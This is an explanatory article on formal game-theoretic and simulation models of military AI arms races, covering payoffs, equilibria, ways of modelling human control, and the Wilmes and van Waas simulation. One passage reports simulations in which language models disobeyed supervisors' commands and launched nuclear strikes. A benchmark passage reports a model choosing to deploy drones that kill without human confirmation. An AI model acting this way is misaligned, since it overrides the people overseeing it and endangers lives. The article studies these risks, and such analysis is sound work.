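# When do military AI arms races persist? What two-nation formal models show

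## What does it mean for a military AI race to persist in a formal model?

A formal model of an arms race is a simplified mathematical description of what rival states can choose and what each gains or loses from every combination of choices. During the Cold War, analysts used such models to study the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. More recent models apply the same methods to military artificial intelligence (AI), which includes software that picks out targets, flies drones or recommends strikes, with varying degrees of human approval.

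The standard formal model has two states, a leading state that starts with greater military or technological capability and a trailing state that starts with less. Each decides how heavily to arm. In models built for AI, each also decides how much human control to keep, meaning the degree to which people must approve, supervise or be able to stop what a military AI system does. Control usually reduces speed or fighting strength or requires more staff, so a state that fears its rival has a reason to give some of it up. A race is under way when each state's arming, or its loosening of control, responds to the other's. Whether the race persists depends on the model's assumptions and on how its builder defines "persist".

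In February 2026, 85 countries attended the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, the third since the series began in The Hague in 2023. Only 35 of them signed a non-binding list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). The United States and China did not sign. Three weeks later, 40 countries had endorsed the list, but it was still the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China had endorsed, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. China had endorsed the 2023 document and the United States the 2024 one (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

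The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead. The term comes from game theory, where it has an exact meaning that may or may not fit this case.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the decisions of several parties, called players, affect one another. Here the players are two states. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in the simplest game is a single choice to arm or hold back. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including safety, money and the risk of accidents.

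Suppose each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In the table, the leading state's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Trailing state holds back | Trailing state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading state holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leading state arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the trailing state holds back, the leading state gets 3 from holding back as well and 4 from arming. If the trailing state arms, the leading state gets 1 from holding back and 2 from arming. A best response is the strategy that gives a state the most against a given strategy of its rival. Arming is the best response in both cases, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same numbers apply to the trailing state, so both arm and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

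Mutual arming is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. A state that stopped arming while the other continued would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by arming alone.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to an essay on disarmament at E-International Relations, it describes states only if each likes having more weapons than the other, dreads having fewer, and would still rather see both sides less armed than both more armed.

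The payoff for arming alone might fall from 4 to 2.5 because a one-sided lead adds little security for the resources it takes, or because a weapon that runs without supervision is likely to fail. Restraint then yields 3 and arming 2.5 if the rival holds back, while restraint still yields 1 and arming 2 if the rival arms. Arming is no longer dominant, and the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual arming. This game is usually called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

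Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each state expects of the other. Suppose the leading state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is then 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from restraint and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from arming, so restraint is better only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither state did. Mutual restraint is called the payoff-dominant equilibrium (better for both), and mutual arming the risk-dominant one (safer for a state unsure what its rival will do).

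Economists have run stag hunts with volunteers, and the disarmament essay reports that people cooperate more when they lose less by cooperating alone, but not when only the payoff for mutual cooperation rises. In the model, both changes should help. With the numbers above, a state that shows restraint alone loses 1, the difference between 2 and 1. Raising the payoff for lone restraint from 1 to 1.8 lowers the confidence that a state needs from 67 per cent to about 29. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4 lowers it to 40 per cent. Volunteers in a laboratory are very different from defence ministries, so the experiments only hint at what might move states towards restraint.

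In another game, called deadlock, both states prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint. Lowering the payoff for mutual restraint in the first table from 3 to 1.5 produces a deadlock. Each state still arms whatever the other does, but neither wants an enforceable treaty, which would leave both better off in a prisoner's dilemma. Deadlock may describe states that see military strength as part of their standing in the world.

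The refusals in Spain are consistent with all three games. The United States and China may each have found arming better whatever the other did. They may have preferred mutual restraint but doubted that they would get it. Or at least one of them may want autonomous forces for their own sake. China's delegation spoke at the summit of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but a country could say this in any of the three games without limiting its weapons. Waldersee's sources also gave a reason unrelated to military AI, saying that strained relations between the United States and Europe made several countries slow to sign joint texts.

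Diplomacy since then has not narrowed the possibilities much. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a stronger text, and the lack of binding rules is weak evidence of what the other states prefer. Researchers who build games with AI-specific payoffs, such as the cost of a disaster that harms both sides, are in effect arguing about which of these orderings is right.

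### Three meanings of persistence

A race can persist in the sense that both states arm in equilibrium. Neither has a reason to stop on its own, so both keep arming as long as the payoffs stay the same. Their arsenals don't have to grow. Two states that keep the same large arsenals for fifty years, replacing what wears out, are in such an equilibrium if neither would gain by disarming alone.

A race can also persist in the sense that stocks of weapons grow without limit. If each state sets this year's stock at 10 units plus half of its rival's stock last year, and both start from nothing, their stocks go to 10, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20. If each state instead adds 1.1 times its rival's stock, the sequence runs 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and never levels off. This multiplier is the states' reactivity, the amount by which a state increases its own arming in response to a given increase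 by its rival. Both pairs of states arm for ever, but only the more reactive pair has a runaway race. No state could pay for a runaway race indefinitely, so something outside the model, such as bankruptcy, war or a treaty, would have to end the growth.

In models of AI, a race can also persist in the sense that human control keeps falling. Each state hands another decision to its machines, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. This can happen while budgets stay flat or even shrink, since replacing human operators saves money. The fall must end once neither state has any human control left to give up, but it can stop well before then, with both states at a level of control lower than either would like and neither willing to raise it alone. Whether the race still persists at that point depends on whether the modeller defines persistence as remaining in that equilibrium or as a continuing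 fall in control.

### Winning, dominant and equilibrium strategies

A winning strategy guarantees victory for the state that follows it, whatever its rival does. Such a strategy can exist only in a model that defines victory. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates a race between a hegemon and a rising nation, and defines the winner as the state with the more effective autonomous fleet after 30 simulated years. The two-by-two game above has payoffs but no definition of victory, so neither state can have a winning strategy in it.

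A winning strategy differs from a dominant one. Arming is dominant for both states in the prisoner's dilemma, but it guarantees each only a payoff of at least 2 rather than victory. A winning strategy can also be a bad choice. Suppose that victory is worth 5 to the leading state, a stand-off is worth 2, and the only plan certain to bring victory costs 6. The plan wins whatever the trailing state does, but it leaves the leading state with a payoff of −1. A government that cares about its costs will take the stand-off if it can get it.

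An equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the rival does in that equilibrium, but it may be a poor response to anything else. In the stag hunt, for example, restraint yields a payoff of 3 if the other state also holds back and 1 if the other state arms. So a proof that the leading state can always win does not show whether it will choose to, or whether the trailing state will give up.

### Models that derive choices and models that assume them

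In an equilibrium model, the modeller writes down the payoffs and works out what each state would choose. In a simulation with fixed decision rules, the modeller specifies the behaviour directly, using a rule such as "ten units plus half of the rival's stock". Running the simulation does not show whether a state would do better by behaving differently.

The best-known rule of this sort is Lewis Fry Richardson's model, which Ron P. Smith describes as a pair of differential equations (equations for rates of change) that capture a process of action and reaction. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, connected it to the theory of choice by expressing it as reaction curves, which give a state's best weapons stock for each possible stock of its opponent. Where the two states' curves cross, each is making its best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. Intriligator's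 version also allows for the strategy and constraints that Richardson's neglects. Simaan and Cruz (1975, cited in *Formal Models of Arms Races*) treated Richardson's model as a differential game, in which players choose their actions continuously over time.

Suppose a state has a stock of *x* weapons, its rival has *y*, and the state's payoff is *x*(10 + *y*/2) − *x*²/2. Each weapon is worth more when the rival has more, and the cost of the arsenal rises with the square of its size. The payoff is highest where its derivative with respect to *x*, 10 + *y*/2 − *x*, is zero, so the state's best response is *x* = 10 + *y*/2. This is the same rule as before, with the same resting point of 20 each.

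If the cost of arming doubles, so that the last term is *x*², the best response becomes *x* = 5 + *y*/4, and the two states settle at about 6.7 each. In a simulation with the old rule, they would still reach 20 unless the modeller rewrote the rule. Claims about how a tax, a sanction or a treaty would affect a race are therefore safer when they come from a model in which the states can respond to the measure.

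Simulations can combine details that few equilibrium models could handle at once. Wilmes and van Waas include procurement delays, training times and errors of around 25 per cent in each side's estimate of the other. They ran the model 5,000 times with different settings. The share of runs that end in a race depends on the settings they chose, so it is not the real-world chance of a race. A race that lasts to the end of a run does so because the model's rules keep it going, which leaves open whether either state would have been wiser to stop.

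### Is there an arms race to model?

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the master's thesis behind the simulation, takes its definition of an arms race from a 1967 article by Caspary, who was responding to Richardson. Under this definition, a build-up is an arms race if the states perceive themselves as militarily insecure, the arming burdens the economy, and the states perceive grievances between them. The insecurity condition ties one side's arming to the other's. The burden condition rules out cheap, routine modernisation, and the grievance condition separates rivals from allies who happen to arm at the same time.

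In the two-by-two game, the low payoff of 1 for holding back alone represents insecurity, and the burden accounts for part of the gap between the payoffs of 3 and 2. Grievance has no separate payoff, though it is one reason a rival's advantage would hurt.

Wilmes applies the conditions to the United States and China. She cites the Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1996, when China could not deter an American show of force close to its shores, as evidence of insecurity. She cites Xi Jinping's speeches against foreign dominance in Asia as evidence of grievance. Her evidence for an economic burden, export restrictions and tariffs, is the least convincing because those are costs of a trade conflict, and we can learn little from them about the cost of arming.

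Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He then applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires the military spending of two or more nations to grow abnormally at the same time. The growth must come from their rivalry and not from domestic causes, and the nations must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies.

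Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the requirements about capabilities and policies, but he thinks they do not meet the one about spending. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. Scharre contrasts these rates with an estimate that American military AI research and development came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", a contest over whose military can make use of the technology.

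Whether a build-up counts as a race depends largely on the threshold. Wilmes and van Waas count a race when a state's defence spending rises by more than 50 per cent in five years, or about 8.4 per cent a year. A build-up can therefore count as a race in their simulation but not under Wallace's definition.

The American figures have also changed since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous systems. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current budget.

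There are good reasons to discount the jump. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget. Task & Purpose quotes a Pentagon official saying the request combines all of the department's unmanned efforts, so part of the increase is existing work under a new heading. The request is also not an appropriation, and Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides. Scharre's spending argument is weaker than it was in 2021, but one country's budget proposal cannot overturn it.

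If Scharre is right, models that define a race by growing budgets describe something that could happen but has not happened yet. His argument would weaken models of human control much less, because he describes the process they are meant to represent. He calls it an "arms race in speed," in which one state automates to react faster, its rival feels less safe and automates too, and people lose control of the fighting without either side gaining an advantage. In the two-by-two game, "hold back" can stand for keeping a person in the chain of approval and "arm" for letting the machine fire by itself. The reasoning about best responses stays the same and does not depend on the level of spending.

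The models assume that states react to each other, an assumption that needs to be tested against evidence. *Arms Race Modeling* tested twelve pairs of countries whose rivalries scholars commonly describe as arms races, and in most pairs each side's spending was statistically independent of the other's. Militaries can also cut corners for reasons unrelated to a rival. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. So a fall in safety or human control does not by itself show that two states are racing.

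Scharre also sees pressure to keep control, since commanders want weapons they can trust and forces that obey them. In the game, that lowers the payoff for loosening control alone from 4 towards 2.5. If it falls below 3, restraint by both becomes an equilibrium. How far it falls depends on what else a state loses when it loosens control, and a modeler can work that out only after deciding how to represent control.

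## How do the models represent human control?

Modellers put human control into their equations in five main ways. The table gives the simplest rule for each and shows who suffers when control is weak.

| Representation | Rule | Who bears the cost of weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel and training | Number of machines = budget ÷ (price of a machine + operators per machine × cost of an operator) | The rival, which faces a larger force |
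| Ceiling on autonomy | Autonomy level ≤ permitted level | The state with the stricter ceiling, if its rival goes further |
| Safety level | Speed = capability − safety level | The rival, which loses ground, and often both through accidents |
| Loss of control | Expected payoff = (1 − *q*) × payoff without a disaster − *q* × damage | Both states, or the owner alone |
| Cost of using force | Attack if chance of success × value of the prize > cost of fighting | The country under attack and its allies |

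The personnel rule represents human control as a staffing requirement. Suppose a state has a budget of 120, and a drone and a trained operator each cost 1. The state can field 60 drones with one operator per drone, or 100 with one operator for every five drones. The rule has no term for accidents, so the state gains by cutting operators whatever its rival does.

A ceiling on autonomy is a limit that a law, a treaty or a military's own doctrine sets on what machines may do without people. If only one state has a ceiling, it gives up strength that its rival can keep. If both have one, they lose the reason to compete in autonomy beyond it, but they can still compete in numbers, as they did in the simulation Wilmes built for her thesis, which the Dutch research organisation TNO published in 2023.

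In models of a race to develop a technology, a state's speed is often its capability minus its safety level. A leading state with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.6 advances at a speed of 0.4. A trailing state with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2 advances at 0.5 and overtakes the leader.

In the loss-of-control rule, *q* is the probability that a system escapes its operators' control and does serious damage. A state has a selfish reason to keep control if its own choice affects *q* and it would suffer some of the damage. The last rule concerns the decision to go to war. Autonomous weapons can reduce a state's losses in a war or make it more likely to win.

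### The ten-level scale

A ceiling needs a scale. The best-known one comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published it in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In slightly shortened form, its levels are:

1. The human makes the whole decision.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
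4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human.
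10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

Level five requires a person to approve each action before it happens. If nobody answers, the weapon does nothing. At level six, the action goes ahead if nobody answers, so the weapon fires when its operator has too many alerts to deal with.

Military writers more often use three categories, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) takes from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, people select and engage targets. With a human on the loop, robots select and engage targets while a person watches and can step in, as at level six. With a human out of the loop, robots do this and nobody can step in. Level five fits the first category only loosely, because the computer picks the target and the person approves its choice.

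Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation are in rank order, but the steps between them need not be equal. Moving from level five to six might save a military thousands of operators, while moving from eight to nine might save none. A modeller who makes each level cheaper than the last by the same amount is adding an assumption that Sheridan and Verplank did not make.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) replaces the single scale with a weighted score for five dimensions: how well the state deploying a weapon understands it, can predict it, can override it in real time and can audit its decisions afterwards, and how much time the state has to intervene. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30. The weights are a judgement, because the paper reports finding no published research that sets them. A weighted score also lets strength in one dimension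 make up for weakness in another, so if the weights add up to 1, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 0.70.

Either measure can overstate how much control people have. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve a targeting system's outputs. This nominally counts as level five, but the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that "human-in-the-loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

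During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Psychologists call such over-reliance automation bias. The opposite mistake, distrusting a machine too soon, is algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) looks for both in an experiment that compares the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify targets in a hypothetical military task with help from an algorithm or a human analyst.

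When human control exists only on paper, the state in the models still pays for its operators, as in the personnel rule, but *q* hardly falls. A rival would also have difficulty detecting this, because an inspector could count operators more easily than measure how carefully they think.

### Who bears the damage

Suppose two states each get a payoff of 10 if both keep control. A state that loosens control gains a military edge that raises its own payoff by 2 and lowers its rival's by 2. Its weapons also cause accidents with an expected damage of 3. The cases in the table differ only in who bears that damage.

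| Who bears the damage of 3 | What a state gains by loosening control | What both states do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 2 − 3 = −1 | Keep control | 10 |
| Both equally | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Loosen control | 7 |
| The rival | 2 − 0 = 2 | Loosen control | 7 |

If both states loosen control, their advantages cancel out and each gets a payoff of 7, however the damage is divided. They avoid this outcome only if the weapons' owner bears more than two-thirds of the damage; otherwise they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A state is restrained by making its weapons more dangerous to itself, but not by making them more dangerous to its rival.

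In this example the edge is worth the same whatever the rival does. If falling behind is very harmful, states may race even when the whole risk falls on the owner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which each of two players develops AI safely or unsafely. If each must make one choice and keep to it throughout, two safe players get 59 each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe player loses everything if it has a disaster, and otherwise gets 121.6 against a safe player or 68 against another unsafe one.

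If the risk of disaster is below 51.5 per cent, a player does better by being unsafe even against a safe rival, so mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium. Above that point, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium too, because 121.6 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster is less than the 59 each player gets from mutual safety. Mutual unsafe development remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches 92.1 per cent, because a player facing an unsafe rival would rather take a large chance of losing everything than accept the 5.4 it would get by being safe. These payoffs describe an abstract contest, not an actual military one, so the percentages mean little outside it.

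A state that holds back may still suffer a disaster caused by its rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each state's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, so a state that holds back removes only its own part of the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. It goes further and assumes that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The damage is then the same whether a state waits or races, so it doesn't affect the state's choice. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that waits can expect to survive, and a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

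The assumption about waiting is a strong one for military AI, because a state that keeps operators in charge of its own missiles removes one source of accidents even if its rival's missiles remain dangerous.

### Recent models in which control or safety is a choice

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let states choose something close to human control, though usually in a race to build advanced AI rather than in the use of weapons. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries each choose a safety policy *s* between 0 and 1. A choice of 1 is a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and anything lower is a race. A country that races gains a speed advantage over one that pauses. It gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from losing control can be larger than the value of winning.

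The winner avoids a catastrophe with probability *s*, so a winner that chose *s* = 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Only the winner's choice affects this risk, so a country's caution protects nobody if its rival wins. Pausing makes a country's own victory safe but also makes its rival more likely to win.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a simpler model, in which each country chooses how much effort to put into alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment slows the growth of AI capability. A country's security is its capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, *ψ*. The paper concludes that countries in a Nash equilibrium push alignment down to the lowest workable level, below what would be best for the world.

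Suppose that a country's capability is 6 if it is careful and 10 if it hurries. Hurrying adds 4 to its security whatever its rival does and whatever the value of *ψ*, so even a country that didn't care about its rival would hurry. The value of *ψ* determines whether the countries are better off when both hurry or when both are careful. If *ψ* is 0.5, each gets 3 when both are careful and 5 when both hurry, so they are in a deadlock and would not want a treaty. If *ψ* is 1.5, each gets −3 when both are careful and −5 when both hurry.

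The paper calls its model a prisoner's dilemma, but with these payoffs it is one only if *ψ* is above 1. The paper also discusses a danger to everyone, that AI will outgrow people's ability to check what it does, but the security equation leaves this danger out, so it cannot affect what the countries choose.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of games for testing language models, includes a scenario in which the choice itself concerns human approval of lethal force. The defence minister of a medium-sized state has prototype strike drones that can kill without human confirmation, and must either accept verifiable limits on them or deploy them quickly. The scenario describes the payoffs in words. If both sides accept limits, they keep rough military parity and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. If both accelerate, they face a constant risk of misfires. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate,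 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

The scenario is meant to be a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that accelerated alone would also suffer misfires, and a modeller who assumed these were harmful enough would get a stag hunt instead.

CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, applies the prisoner's dilemma and backward induction (working out the last move first) to lethal autonomous weapons. It argues that these weapons push states towards escalation by speeding up decisions and obscuring intentions. This subject is closer to the military problem than a race to AGI is, but the argument is more about how crises escalate than about how much human control a state would choose.

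### Klerx's model of AI and human enhancement

Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, describes two major powers that divide their research budgets between AI and human enhancement, which includes biological, genetic and cybernetic changes to soldiers. Each power's technology accumulates from one period to the next. In the one-period version, Player A's payoff is:

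*U* = *α* (if its lead in AI exceeds a threshold) + *β* (if its lead in enhancement exceeds a threshold) − *C*

Here *α* and *β* are the values of dominance in each field and *C* is the cost of A's investments. Player B has a matching payoff.

Neither human control nor instability is a variable. Klerx mentions loss of control and accidental escalation as dangers of rapid investment in AI, and suggests that other modellers could add a penalty for moving too fast. The cost term in the multi-period version can include risks. In the one-period version, though, *C* depends only on a power's own investments, so adding the danger to *C* would represent accidents as harming only the power that lost control of its AI system.

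Klerx names several types of equilibrium but does not solve the model for any of them. If one field is more valuable or cheaper, both powers may invest heavily in it, and if neither field is clearly better, they may choose between them at random. This plausibly describes where the money would go but does not establish whether a race persists.

The division of the budget could still help to model human control. A state that wants fast decisions can take people out of them or try to make people faster, and Klerx expects enhanced soldiers to process information more quickly. If enhancement worked well enough, keeping a person in charge would slow decisions less. But Klerx also counts outside help from AI as cognitive enhancement, and a soldier who relies on that help may exercise little control.

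### Autonomy and the cost of using force

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* is a doctoral dissertation about whether autonomous weapons make states more willing to fight. It was submitted in August 2023, and RAND, an American research organisation, published it in July 2026. It uses a game in which the United States tries to deter a rival major power from using force against a third country by making a credible commitment.

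Autonomous weapons can raise the competitor's payoff by improving its chance of success, lowering the economic costs of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. Suppose the third country is worth 10 to an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of success, and war costs 6 and brings political benefits of 0.5 (these numbers are not from the dissertation). The expected payoff is 5 + 0.5 − 6 = −0.5, so the attacker does not attack. Raising the chance of success to 60 per cent, cutting the cost to 5 or raising the political benefits to 1.5 would increase the payoff to 0.5 and make an attack worthwhile.

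The dissertation finds that none of these effects is certain, but that each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force. It recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its own prospects in a war and makes mobilisation cheaper, since this makes its commitment more credible. It does not recommend concentrating on making the fighting itself cheaper. A competitor that saw the United States follow this advice might well respond by acquiring more weapons, so a policy that deters war could still intensify an arms race.

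The dissertation also finds that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against a common view, shared by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, that replacing soldiers with machines makes wars politically easier to start. But answers about a hypothetical war may not predict how people would react to real casualties, and a government may care about political benefits other than public support.

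Models of this kind can easily confuse removing soldiers from danger with reducing human control. A remotely piloted drone keeps its pilot out of danger, but a person still makes every decision. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether such vehicles will make conflict free of human casualties, and the same question applies to vehicles that fly themselves. A lower death toll in a model therefore represents the absence of soldiers, which can come with any level of human control.

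When states lose less by using force, what they can threaten also changes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager consider a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that does not. They argue that when the weapons reduce what the challenger would lose by carrying out its threat, some signals that require little sacrifice become credible too, although theorists have often argued that a threat is believed only if making it requires sacrifice. Being able to make such threats credible gives a trailing state another reason to want the weapons.

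A state may give up human control over its nuclear weapons because the danger to itself makes its threats more credible. An opponent may doubt that any leader would order a launch that invites retaliation, but with an automated system, no leader would have to give the order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that leaders can use such systems to commit themselves to carrying out a threat. In its survey experiments with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public, automated threats were more credible in a limited set of circumstances. The respondents were only reading about a crisis, and a government in one may judge such threats differently.

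The Soviet Union built a partly comparable system, Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if its leaders could not respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a trailing state could loosen human control even though it gains no speed or strength from doing so.

### When control improves performance

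The personnel, ceiling and safety rules all assume that human control reduces strength or speed, and sometimes it does. A crew may not have time to approve firing the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles seconds before they hit. A drone that needs a radio link to its operator can fail when the enemy jams the link.

In other cases control makes a force more effective. The plane that the American system shot down in 2003 belonged to an ally, so operators who had used their minute to check would have saved it and its crew. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) also points to past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly attacked friendly or civilian targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands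 and launched nuclear strikes. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and did not control real weapons, but a commander would gain nothing from a weapon that behaved this way.

Human judgement may also help in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports an argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI system programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. However, the paper also says AI could make some decisions more rational.

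Delegating decisions to machines may not save much time. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), much of the delay in cyber operations comes from working out what the people involved want, and this delay might remain even if machines made all the decisions.

A model can allow for both kinds of case by letting strength rise and then fall as control increases. Let *h* be the level of human control, from 0 to 1, and let strength be 10 + 6*h* − 6*h*². Strength is 10 with either no control or full control, and peaks at 11.5 when *h* is 0.5. Two rival states that start with full control therefore both loosen it to 0.5 and stop there. If their citizens would prefer 0.8, rivalry still pushes the states below that level, but a state that stays at 0.8 is only 0.54 weaker than it would be at 0.5.

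This would stop control from falling, but it might not end the race in weapons. In the earlier example, two states with a best response of *x* = 10 + *y*/2 each settled at 20 weapons. If better control makes weapons more reliable and raises the 10 to 12, each state settles at 24.

States also have to know that control helps them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that racing without safeguards brings neither a lasting advantage nor more security. If so, governments now cutting safeguards to get ahead are making a mistake. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that fear of an adversary's use of AI may speed up delegation more than real advances in capability do. If two states wrongly believed they were strongest with no control, both would choose zero control and lose 1.5 compared with the best level. Since both would lose the same amount, neither would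 fall behind, so neither could discover the error by comparing itself with its rival.

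## What happens when a leading state that demands more human control races a rising one?

Wilmes built her simulation to find out when such a contest turns into an arms race and which state ends up ahead. The simulation is a system dynamics model, a set of equations for stocks (such as the drones a state has in service), the flows that increase or reduce them, and the delays involved. It does not compute an equilibrium, because each state follows fixed rules throughout the run. Wilmes did the work for Delft University of Technology while based at TNO. Rob van Waas, who coached her at TNO, co-wrote the shorter account published in the *NATO STO Review* in 2024.

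### How the two states arm

Each state estimates how many autonomous systems its rival has, multiplies that number by its desired margin of superiority to set a target, and orders enough systems to reach it. Suppose the trailing state has 500 systems and the leading state has 1,000. If the trailing state overestimates its rival's total by 25 per cent and wants 1.2 times that estimate, it aims for 1,500 systems and orders 1,000. Authorisation and procurement can together delay their arrival by up to 12 years.

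During a run, a state's desired margin grows when its rival has better systems, more military personnel, or more weapons of other kinds than it does. These comparisons represent the threat that each state perceives.

The rule comes from a small model that Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, wrote in 1984 in the tradition of Richardson's equations. In that model, as Kreutzer describes in *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races*, two countries begin with 100 units of arms each and want only parity, but if one overestimates the other's arms by 10 per cent, both stocks keep growing. The first country builds up to 110 to match its estimate, the second matches the 110, the first then estimates 121, and so on. When both countries' estimates were biased, the race continued even when each aimed to have 15 per cent less than its rival. The stocks shrank only in a run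 in which each aimed for 50 per cent less.

Wilmes adds technology and budgets. In her model, each system has a level of autonomy and a level of technical sophistication, which depends on components such as sensors and chips. The system's effectiveness is a weighted average of the two, with autonomy given at least half the weight. Both levels rise along an S-shaped curve as research advances, at a pace set outside the model. Wilmes justifies this assumption by noting that much of the demand for AI is civilian, but it means neither state can speed up its technology by spending more.

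When a state orders more autonomous systems than it has budgeted for, it raises its defence spending and buys fewer weapons of other kinds. The model takes economic growth rates as inputs, at 1 to 7 per cent a year for the leading state and 5 to 10 per cent for the trailing one. An economy therefore grows at the same rate whether the government spends 2 per cent of national income on defence or half of it.

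### Human control as a staffing bill

The leading state's stricter standards take the form of more operators for each system and longer training. For each run, Wilmes draws values from these ranges:

| | Leading state | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Operators per system, before autonomy reduces the need | 0.5 to 10 | 0.01 to 2 |
| Maintenance staff per system | 0.01 to 5 | 0.01 to 5 |
| Training time | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years |
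| Training cost per person | $5,000 to $25,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Other cost per person | $50,000 to $250,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |

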